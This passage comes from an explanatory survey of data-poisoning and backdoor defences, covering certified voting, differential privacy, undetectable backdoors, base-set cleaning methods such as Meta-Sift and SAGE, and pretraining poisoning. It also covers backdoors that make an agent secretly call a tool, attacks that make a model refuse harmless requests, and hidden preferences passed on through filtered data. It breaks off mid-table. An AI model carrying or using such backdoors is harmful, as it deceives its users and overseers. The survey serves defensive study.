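For the cat example on CIFAR-10, the lead is 40% of the votes and each part has 200 images, which gives 0.2 × 250 = 50. Models that learn from less data would therefore give a better guarantee. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on more varied copies of each image, such as ones with altered colours or angles. The vote then tolerated about twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

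### Certificates for language models

Fine-tuning a pretrained model is another way to learn from less data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses it to extend voting to models that write text. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token influences all the later ones. A guarantee for the tenth token therefore means little if an attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker have all the models vote on every token, and the weakest vote determines the guarantee for the whole passage.

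They distinguish two guarantees. Stability means an attack cannot change any token. Validity means an attack cannot produce a particular harmful output, though it may change the wording in other ways. Validity is often more useful, since a harmless answer can begin with many different words.

In their largest test by number of models, they divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them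 in parallel would remove the delay but require the same amount of computation.

Guarantees for free-form text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models with one to four billion parameters on people's preferences between answers, with the data split into 20 parts. With the best voting method they tried, the certified stable passage averaged about eight tokens against one poisoned example and about one token against nine.

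Voting can still help when an attack exceeds the certified limit. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any certificate with 20 parts can cover, an existing attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the vote.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model contains a backdoor, all 500 copies start with it, and the vote offers no certified protection. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require training each model from scratch on its own small share of the text.

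### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits each sample's influence on the model by adding randomness to training. It was originally meant to stop people from working out whether a particular person's record was in the data. Wang and colleagues point out that defences against privacy attacks and defences against poisoning can share the goal of a model that hardly responds to a change in any one sample.

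In its simplest form, the definition compares two training sets that differ in one sample. For every possible set of outcomes A, it requires

P(A) ≤ e^η × Q(A)

where P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities that training on the first and the second set produces an outcome in A, and η is a constant that the engineer chooses. (The usual symbol is ε, which stands for the contamination rate here.) To meet the requirement, engineers commonly cap the size of each sample's gradient and add random noise to the total, often with a slightly weaker guarantee that allows a small probability of failure.

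The limit for one sample implies a limit for several. If m samples differ, the probability of any outcome can grow by a factor of at most e^(mη). Suppose η = 0.1, and training on clean data would produce a model with some harmful behaviour 0.1% of the time. Ten poisoned samples could raise this to at most 0.27%, and 50 could raise it to at most 15%. With 100, the limit exceeds 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The defence therefore assumes that the attacker controls only a few samples. It also assumes that the noise is truly random and out of the attacker's reach.

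A smaller η extends the protection but requires more noise, and the limit applies to valid samples too. At η = 0.1, adding the only example of a rare subgroup can raise the model's probability of classifying that example correctly by a factor of at most 1.11, such as from 10% to 11%. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of language-model security, recommends differential privacy against poisoning because it keeps a model from memorising individual data points, but calls preventing poisoning in large language-model pipelines an open problem.

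### Using the age of the data

A limit on the number of poisoned samples is hard to justify when anyone can contribute data, because an attacker can keep posting text online or pose as many users. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attack in time instead. They assume that the attacker cannot falsify the date on which a sample became available, for example by making a sample posted today look two years old. The attacker can still choose when to post, and can even block someone's upload and submit it later.

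Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model every month on recent data and has the latest k models vote. If an attack began at most eight months ago, it can have affected only the latest eight models. Suppose there are 24 models, each trained on one month of data, and the 16 oldest favour one label over its closest rival by 13 votes to 3. Even if the eight newest all vote for the rival, the label wins by 13 to 11, however many samples the attacker planted in those eight months.

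A similar argument applies to attacks that began earlier but lasted a limited time. If each model trains on one month of data, a six-month attack can affect at most six models. If each model trains on three months of data, the same attack can affect up to eight, because each month's samples go into three models.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 sections a headline came from. A model trained on the latest month was right on 54% of the next month's headlines. Wang and Feizi report that a vote of 24 such models lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, the vote's predictions were provably safe from attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

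This defence needs little extra training, because many companies already retrain their models regularly and can keep the old ones. However, old data may no longer describe the present. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was 59% accurate, while one trained on the latest 12 months was only 26% accurate. A vote of old models also tends to reject correct answers that depend on something new, much as a vote of many small models rejects those that depend on something rare. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who plants samples for years.

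### Backdoors that no one can detect

All the defences above apply during training, so a company that buys a finished model cannot use them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that inspecting the model may not reveal a backdoor planted by the supplier. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants advice on which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to get approved.

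One construction adds a hidden check to any model, based on the digital signatures that secure online messages. Without the secret key, nobody who only queries the model can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. The other construction withstands a full inspection of the model and its training data, but applies only to certain simple networks. For this one, the firm uses the correct data and training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. A search for outliers would fail because the data contains none.

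The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, which some modern cryptography also relies on, have no efficient solution. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a working version of the second construction. These results concern an attacker who controls training. Goldwasser and her co-authors suspect that an attacker who only poisons data could not achieve the same secrecy, since methods such as spectral signatures can find many planted samples.

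They also looked for ways to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, and found weaknesses in each. The client could keep training the model, but the signature-based backdoor survives further training. Adding random noise to each input can work only if the client knows roughly how much the attacker changes an input. The client could demand a proof that the firm trained the model correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and it would not help a client who relies on the firm to design the training procedure.

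### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found a defence that provably works for some tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from a 1980s technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo some n, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

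The same approach works for a model whose correct predictions follow a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x\*, the user does the following:

1. Choose two random points that lie on a straight line with x\*, in such a way that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs.
2. Ask the model for its predictions at both points, and extend the line through them to x\*.
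3. Repeat this many times and take the median.

The attacker may have corrupted the prediction at x\* and everywhere near it, but the user never queries the model at x\* directly. If the model is accurate on 95% of inputs, it is accurate at both random points at least 90% of the time, so the corrupted pairs cannot move the median far. The user can check the model's average accuracy beforehand with a modest number of labelled samples. Adding noise to x\* does not give this protection, because all the noisy copies may fall in the corrupted region.

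Extending the line magnifies small errors. Suppose the two points lie at distances 4 and 5 from x\*, and the correct values there are 9 and 11, so the correct value at x\* is 1. If the model predicts 9.1 and 10.9, the extended line gives 1.9, so errors of 0.1 become an error of 0.9. With many inputs, random points tend to be far from x\*, and the error grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For a model with 100 inputs, the proof requires most of the original predictions to be 2,000 times as accurate as the final ones. A refined version reduces this growth considerably if the noise in the true data is harmless and the user has some fresh labelled samples.

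Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for two other classes of function:

- **Polynomials.** For a polynomial of degree d, the user queries d + 1 points on a line and fits a curve through them. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d for n inputs, which is 160,000 for a quadratic function of 100 inputs, ignoring constants.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These take yes-or-no inputs, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them, and a function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is very small. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. An accurate model must contain the same large weights as the true function, so the algorithm uses the model to find out which products matter. It then estimates their weights from fresh labelled samples and builds a new model.

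For Fourier-heavy functions, the new model is almost independent of which accurate model the supplier delivered, so a backdoor does not carry over to it. The user could instead train a model from scratch, but that may be slower. For decision trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, cleaning the supplied model is fast, while researchers conjecture that learning from random samples alone is slow.

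The method assumes that the true labels are close to a function of one of these kinds and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known range. It assumes nothing about what the backdoor looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, and they present their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for practical models. Image classifiers and language models do not meet the conditions of the current proofs.

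## Using verified clean data to judge the rest, from 2022

Many defences start from a base set, a small collection of samples that the engineer assumes to be clean. A detector can use the base set to learn what good data looks like without distortion from outliers. Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence against backdoors, instead pastes candidate patterns onto clean images to find one that makes a model assign them to one particular class.

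Some engineers can get a base set from a source they trust. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, argue that this is realistic even for models trained on web data, because some websites restrict who can post. Their defence repairs a model without looking for the poisoned samples. It continues training on the trusted images, keeping the parameters close to their old values while pushing the model's internal representations away from the old ones. Trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images) or 2.5% of ImageNet (about 30,000) was enough to repair models backdoored by any of the poisoning attacks they surveyed, and accuracy fell by at most 2%.

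If none of the data sources can be verified, the engineer has to pick the base set from the same data it will be used to judge. That requires already having a way to recognise clean samples, so the problem is circular again.

### How clean a base set has to be

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured what happens when a few bad samples get into the base set. They chose five defences with different purposes and ran each one with a clean base set and with a contaminated one:

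| Defence | Purpose | Measure | Clean base set | Contaminated base set | Bad samples in base set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | Share of poison caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 1 of 100 |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | AUC | 99.92% | 62.78% | 10 of 1,000 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | Attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% | 30 of 1,000 |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | Attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% | 8 of 1,000 |
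| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 20 of 100 |

The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. Deleting half the images at random would remove about half the poisoned ones, far more than the frequency detector caught after a single poisoned image entered its base set.

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both add a reconstructed trigger to some base-set images and retrain the model to ignore it. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images. Zeng and colleagues think this is why it is more sensitive to poisoned images, since a few that train the model to respond to the trigger can outweigh those that train it not to.

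MW-Net was much less fragile. When a fifth of its base set had wrong labels, the same proportion as in the training data, MW-Net was still about 12 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training. Whether the base set must be nearly pure therefore depends on the defence, but four of the five defences failed badly with 3% contamination or less.

Choosing the base set at random is unlikely to produce a clean one. If 5% of the training data is poisoned, only about 1 in 170 random sets of 100 samples will be entirely clean.

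### Automated selection

An outlier detector could pick the base set by keeping the samples with the lowest outlier scores. This is easier than cleaning the whole training set, because the engineer needs only a few clean samples and can reject most of the good ones.

Zeng and colleagues tried five such methods on CIFAR-10. Each had to choose 100 images per class, and the table shows what percentage of its choices in the attacked class were clean:

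| Selection method | Wrong labels (cats as dogs) | Narcissus | Poison Frogs | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 83.3 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| Distance to class average | 92 | 90 | 90 | 63 |
| Distance to reconstructed class centre | 93.3 | 0 | 72.7 | 62 |
| Spectral signatures | 82.7 | 94 | 87 | 76 |
| Early training loss | 69 | 82 | 92.4 | 67 |
| Self-influence | 72 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 70.3 |

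Narcissus and Poison Frogs alter images but leave their labels correct, while BadNets adds a visible trigger and changes the label. Every method did worse than random choice against at least one attack, and none came close to the purity that the frequency detector or I-BAU needs.

The zero in the table means that all 100 images chosen from the attacked class were poisoned. That method uses a trained model to reconstruct a typical image of each class, then picks the images closest to it. The model had been trained on the poisoned data, so the reconstructed image probably included the attacker's trigger.

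The method based on early training loss treats images with a low early loss as suspicious and keeps those with a high loss. This can work against backdoors, which networks often learn quickly, but it can also select mislabelled images as clean, because their early loss is high. When Zeng and colleagues gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, about 90% of the images that this method selected as clean were mislabelled.

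### Human inspection

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people could identify clean data, using 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of each set, using a different attack for each. Three inspectors examined each set, and no inspector examined more than one. The inspectors saw every image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

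The inspectors missed about 8% of the images with only a wrong label. They missed an average of 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the image and the label, and more than 86% when it changed only the image. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90%, so the inspectors were barely better than chance against attacks that changed only the image. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

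Even the better results may not be good enough. If inspectors miss 10.8% of the poisoned images and reject 9% of the clean ones, about 1.3% of the images they approve are poisoned. A base set of 1,000 would then contain about 13 poisoned images, more than the eight that made I-BAU fail. Inspectors might notice more in larger images, since CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, but Zeng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

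### Splitting the data against itself

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part predicts the other part badly. Suppose a class labelled "dog" contains eight dogs and two mislabelled cats. A model trained on the eight dogs will have a high loss on the cats. If it is instead trained on six dogs and both cats, it will probably do well on the two remaining dogs. The loss on the other part is highest when that part contains the cats.

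In mathematical terms, Meta-Sift looks for the subset B of the training data D that maximises

sum of L(θ(B); z) over all samples z outside B

where θ(B) are the parameters of a model trained on B, and L is its loss on a sample. B must contain at least a fraction 1 − ε of the data, with ε no higher than one half. Without this limit, the method could just as well train on the cats and hold out the dogs.

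Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift approximates the search:

1. Train a model on all the data for one pass, with equal weight on every sample.
2. Make a second pass, in which a small auxiliary network gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. After each batch, adjust this network to increase the loss on samples with low weights, and adjust the model to fit those with high weights.
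3. Repeat the first two steps to get several pairs of models and auxiliary networks, usually five.
4. Alter every image at random, for example by cropping, rotating or blurring it, and let each pair weight a differently altered copy.
5. Average the weights and select the images with the highest averages in each class.

In one test on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift could select 5,170 images before the first poisoned one appeared, but only 280 without the random alterations. The whole process took about 500 seconds, compared with 5,411 seconds just to train the model that three of the other selection methods require.

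### Perfect precision and its limits

Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images without including a poisoned one under all 12 attacks on CIFAR-10. It did equally well in the tests on traffic signs, faces and three ten-class portions of ImageNet. I-BAU worked about as well with these selections as with base sets known to be clean. On the traffic signs, the BadNets attack succeeded 10.7% of the time when I-BAU used Meta-Sift's selection, 12.6% when it used a clean base set and 96.6% when it used a random one.

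Meta-Sift is this precise only when it selects a small part of the data. On the traffic signs, it stayed highly precise up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, against the hardest attack. That is enough for most defences that use a base set, but too few to train a good model.

The method also needs most samples to be clean. It selected a clean set when 40% of the samples in the affected classes were poisoned. At 50%, between 12% and 32% of the samples it selected were poisoned, depending on the attack.

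Meta-Sift also relies on a more basic assumption, that poisoning always shifts the distribution of the data, so a model trained on clean samples fits the poisoned ones badly. Zeng and colleagues argue that this holds for any attack, because every attack changes images, labels or both. But a change in the data need not produce a high loss. The cats with pasted hats from the backdoor experiments are still recognisable as cats and correctly labelled. A model trained on ordinary cats might classify most of them correctly, and Meta-Sift would then be unlikely to exclude them.

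Zeng and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the method and had the full training set. One added noise to the poisoned images to lower their loss under a model trained on clean data, and the other added noise to raise their weights under copies of Meta-Sift's networks. The selected sets remained clean both times, because Meta-Sift trains new networks on the altered data. However, the noise also reduced Narcissus's success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so it was no longer much of a threat. The BadNets results are more convincing because that attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. Zeng and colleagues regard the design of a successful adaptive attack as an open question.

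Meta-Sift probably also leaves out rare valid examples, because they tend to have high losses too, so its selection should favour typical images. The base set can be clean without every kind of good sample, but a detector that checks the remaining data for resemblance to typical images could flag valid but unusual ones.

### Verifying bad samples as well as good ones

The 2026 paper *SAGE* argues that inspecting data carefully enough to confirm clean samples may also turn up some poisoned ones, and that a defence should use both. A detector with only clean examples has to treat every departure from them as suspicious, while a few confirmed poisoned examples show what the attack looks like.

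SAGE's standard verified set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A classifier trained on so few images would overfit, so SAGE compares images instead of training on the verified set. The comparison uses features from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection that the attacker has not touched. Each unverified image x gets the score

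g(x) = Σ exp(τ·sim(x, j))·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sim(x, j))

where both sums run over the verified images j, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and sim is the cosine similarity between two images' features. The constant τ determines how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE deletes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

For example, suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to each of the two poisoned examples and 0.6 to each of the 20 clean ones. Its score is about 0.83, so SAGE deletes it, even though the clean examples outnumber the poisoned ones ten to one.

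The main tests used three attacks that leave labels correct and make the model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack planted 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success with SAGE | Poisoned images removed | Total images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% | 0% | 490–497 | 769–995 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% | 0% | 496–500 | 832–858 |
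| Gradient Matching | 75–100% | 0–5% | 480–496 | 827–897 |

Between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean, but deletions never exceeded 2% of the data. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. Against Gradient Matching, EPIc also limited the attack's success rate to 5–10%, but it deleted about 20,000 images, only about 60 of them poisoned.

The paper also reports using Meta-Sift as a filter, deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Meta-Sift evidently can identify some samples that are almost certainly clean but cannot identify which of the others are poisoned.

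SAGE was less effective in harder tests. It lowered the success rates of three versions of Wicked Oddities, a backdoor attack that picks the most useful images to poison, from 90–94% to 27–46%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the 250 poisoned images, but this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

### The cost of verification

Other methods need far more than 22 verified images. De-Pois, an earlier defence, assumes that 20% of the training data is verified, which would mean 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Even with only 22 images to check, the professional inspectors' results suggest that a quick look is useless against attacks that leave labels correct. The SAGE paper assumes that forensic experts will examine each image, at a cost that grows in proportion to the number of images.

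The expert also has to find two poisoned images first. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an expert who examined images at random would need to check about 200 on average. An expert who already knew which class the attacker had chosen would need to check only about 20, because a tenth of that class was poisoned. Building the verified set therefore takes more work than its size suggests, especially when the contamination rate is low.

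Which clean images the expert verifies also matters. SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified set covered all classes equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when the clean examples came from random classes. With random sampling, it also needed about five poisoned examples, instead of two, to find a similar share of the poison.

Verification mistakes could be serious. By the formula above, if an expert wrongly approved two poisoned images, and another poisoned image resembled all four poisoned examples equally, its score could not reach 0.5. The paper acknowledges that it did not test such mistakes. It also leaves open how SAGE would perform against an attacker who varies the poisoned images so that the confirmed examples reveal little about the rest.

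### Choosing a detector without labels

Verified samples would also help an engineer decide which detector to use. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detection algorithms on 57 data sets. None of the 14 algorithms that used no labels was statistically better than all the others in that group.

Most of the algorithms designed to combine labelled and unlabelled data beat the best label-free algorithm when given labels for just 1% of the outliers in the training set. In a set of 10,000 samples with 500 outliers, that would be five labels. Ordinary classifiers needed labels for about 10% of the outliers to do the same.

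Han and colleagues then planted specific kinds of outlier to learn why the best detector varied so much. A nearest-neighbour detector did best on outliers scattered far from the other data. The local outlier factor (LOF), which flags samples whose surroundings are sparser than their neighbours', did best on outliers close to the inliers but poorly on outliers in tight clusters.

Knowing what kind of outlier to expect can be more useful than having labels. LOF, which uses no labels, beat nearly all the label-based methods at detecting outliers close to the inliers, however many labels those methods had. Labels were most useful for clustered outliers, where a few examples represent the rest. SAGE also relies on a few examples being representative of the rest.

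Labels also protected against masking. When Han and colleagues repeated each outlier up to six times, the label-free detectors' AUC fell by a median of 16%, because repeated outliers no longer look rare. The AUC of the methods that used labels hardly changed.

Choosing an outlier detector without labels is difficult. The best label-free strategies that Ma and colleagues tested only matched an isolation forest with arbitrary settings, which was about as good as the 84th-best of the 297 detectors for each data set. At least one other type of detector beat isolation forests on 28 of the 39 data sets, but none of the strategies could reliably identify the better detectors. One strategy trained a separate classifier for every sample, which took more than 16 days on the largest data set, and still did not significantly beat choosing a detector at random.

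### Setting the threshold

Published results can make label-free detection look easier than it is. *DQS* (2025) points out that many studies of "unsupervised" detection in time series use labelled data to set the threshold, which technically makes their methods supervised. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants* (2025) describes how researchers choose the threshold that gives the best results on test data because they don't know the true share of anomalies.

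One way to set the threshold without labels is to use the highest score in a validation set assumed to be clean. But a single outlier in that set can raise the threshold enough that other outliers go undetected. *DQS* instead proposes asking an expert to label a few cases.

*Unsupervised Deep One-Class Classification with Adaptive Threshold based on Training Dynamics* (2023) sets the threshold without labels by tracking how the ranking of samples changes during training. It chooses the threshold that the fewest samples move far across, assuming that a good detector seldom moves samples between the normal and anomalous groups. On three data sets with anomaly rates of 2.5%, 9.6% and 31.6%, the chosen thresholds stayed close to the true rates. A fixed guess of 10% would have been four times the true rate for the first and less than a third of it for the last. The method still depends on the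 detector's ranking, which would also be stable if the detector consistently gave outliers normal scores.

### A detector that needs no tuning

*From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces OutFormer, a model designed to avoid the choice of detector. OutFormer learned from computer-generated data sets with labelled inliers and outliers of five types. Given a new data set, it uses the training samples as a reference and scores new samples immediately, with no further training or settings to choose.

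They also assembled two much larger benchmarks. OddBench has 690 real tables with descriptions that identify some entries as anomalies, such as fraud or failures. OvRBench has 756 data sets, each made by treating one class as normal and the others as outliers. This kind of repurposing can bias results.

OutFormer had the best average rank of 12 methods on ADBench. Across all three benchmarks, with more than 1,500 data sets, it was statistically tied on AUC with three other methods, including the simple nearest-neighbour detector. But it beat those three methods on a measure based on precision and recall, which is more informative than AUC when outliers are rare.

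OutFormer removes the need for labelled outliers by treating the entire training set as a base set. But the training sets in these experiments contained only inliers, so the results don't show how well OutFormer would work on data that still needs cleaning.

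## Poisoned text in language-model training sets, from 2023

Language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. The largest training set discussed below contains 260 billion tokens. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to finish it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get poisoned text into a training set that Carlini and co-authors demonstrated in work first released in 2023. An attacker can buy expired web addresses that the data set still points to, or edit Wikipedia.

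### What scale changes

Several earlier defences do not carry over to web text. The distance filter and spectral signatures rely on labels, but pretraining text has none, because the model only learns to predict the next token. Web text also comes from many different processes. It includes recipes, court rulings, program code and poems, so much of what a model should learn looks unusual next to the rest. Methods that train a network on the suspect data, delete samples and then train again would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining.

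Researchers in robust statistics measure contamination as a share of the data. Early work on pretraining attacks did the same, typically assuming that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 150,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. If attacks always needed a fixed share, larger training sets would be harder to poison.

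### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

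The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for the largest model.

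The pattern may arise because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nearly all the documents that do contain it are poisoned, however large the rest of the data set is. This fits the lethal dose conjecture, whose limit applies to each input separately. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. This is less likely, because Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a single model with eight billion parameters. For a given number of poisoned samples, it made little difference whether they added 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

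*SilentCall* (2026) reports similar results for backdoors that make an AI agent secretly call a tool. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when almost half the data was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more, backdoors commonly took hold. The clean data mattered because it kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. With too little of it, the backdoor would no longer be hidden.

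The number of poisoned documents needed therefore depends on the behaviour, and producing gibberish is a simple one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The share of poisoned text still matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found that the rise in a model's perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power law in this share.

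### Looking for 250 documents in a million

Suppose a training set contains a million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, so its precision is

0.99 × 250 / (0.99 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750) = 2.4%

A developer who deletes everything flagged loses only 1% of the clean text. That may be acceptable, unless the deleted documents include most of the text on some rare subject. False alarms are a bigger problem for a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place. The detector would flag 10,000 documents in a clean data set and about 10,245 in the poisoned one. To notice the difference, the developer would have to know the false positive rate to within about 0.02 percentage points.

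Real training sets are much larger. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a training set of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents. The detector would flag 2.6 million clean documents along with the same 248 poisoned ones, for a precision of about 0.01%. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need more than 20 years of full-time work.

The detector would still be useful if it caught 99% of the poison. Only two or three of the 250 documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the experiments. An attacker who expected the filter would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 through. A detector with recall r multiplies the number of documents an attacker must plant by 1/(1 − r), which is 100 for a recall of 99% but only 2 for a recall of 50%. The detector's usefulness therefore depends largely on how well it recognises text that an attacker has written to look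 ordinary.

### Filters that do no better than chance

Earlier researchers proposed discarding the training samples with the highest loss, on the assumption that a model learns its ordinary task faster than it learns the poison. Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested this defence against an attack that makes a model refuse harmless requests about a chosen group or topic. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 10,000 samples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the highest-loss samples removed a slightly smaller share of the poisoned samples than random deletion.

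Discarding half the data removed only 48% of the poisoned samples. The remaining 5,000 samples would have included 52 poisoned ones, so the contamination rate rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the poison had a low loss because safety training had already taught the model to refuse requests, and the attack only extended this behaviour to new topics. Poisoned samples could therefore have a low loss, just as they could pass the filters that Koh and colleagues defeated.

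*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines an attack that makes a model leak proprietary training data. The defenders had to find 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones from a mathematics data set. The paper tested three anomaly detectors, each on the instructions, the responses and the two together. It also tested a language model that judged every example for quality and safety. Most of these configurations found no poisoned examples.

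Ordinary quality filters remove more poison, but mostly not by detecting it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They simulated the postings on stored copies of web pages, without altering any live website. About 3.4% of pages had comments, and the text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. Only 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

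The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with poisoned comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments. They make an attack harder by rejecting most web text, whether or not it is poisoned.

### Subliminal learning

A filter might at least be expected to work if it could delete every sample that mentions the unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors described an effect, called subliminal learning, that undermines this expectation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

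1. Instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student's answers often express a liking for cats, although it was trained only on lists of numbers. One proposed explanation is that a model's internal calculations for different tokens overlap, so training it to favour certain numbers also makes "cat" more likely. Every list is an outlier by the definition used here, because it comes from a teacher with an unwanted preference, but a person reading the lists would find nothing about cats.

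The effect was weak or absent when the teacher and student came from different model families. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, training raised the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the share fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Subliminal learning on number lists is therefore an unreliable attack, at least for the openly available models they tested.

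### Phantom Transfer, defence by defence

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents a more practical version of the attack that uses ordinary instructions and short answers instead of numbers and works across model families. The answers came from a teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and the researchers removed any that revealed it. Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

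The researchers tested 11 defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the data. The table shows how often one of the student models, GPT-4.1 Mini, named the target when asked about its favourites. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
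| Word frequencies, general reference text | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, matching clean text | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, uninformed | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
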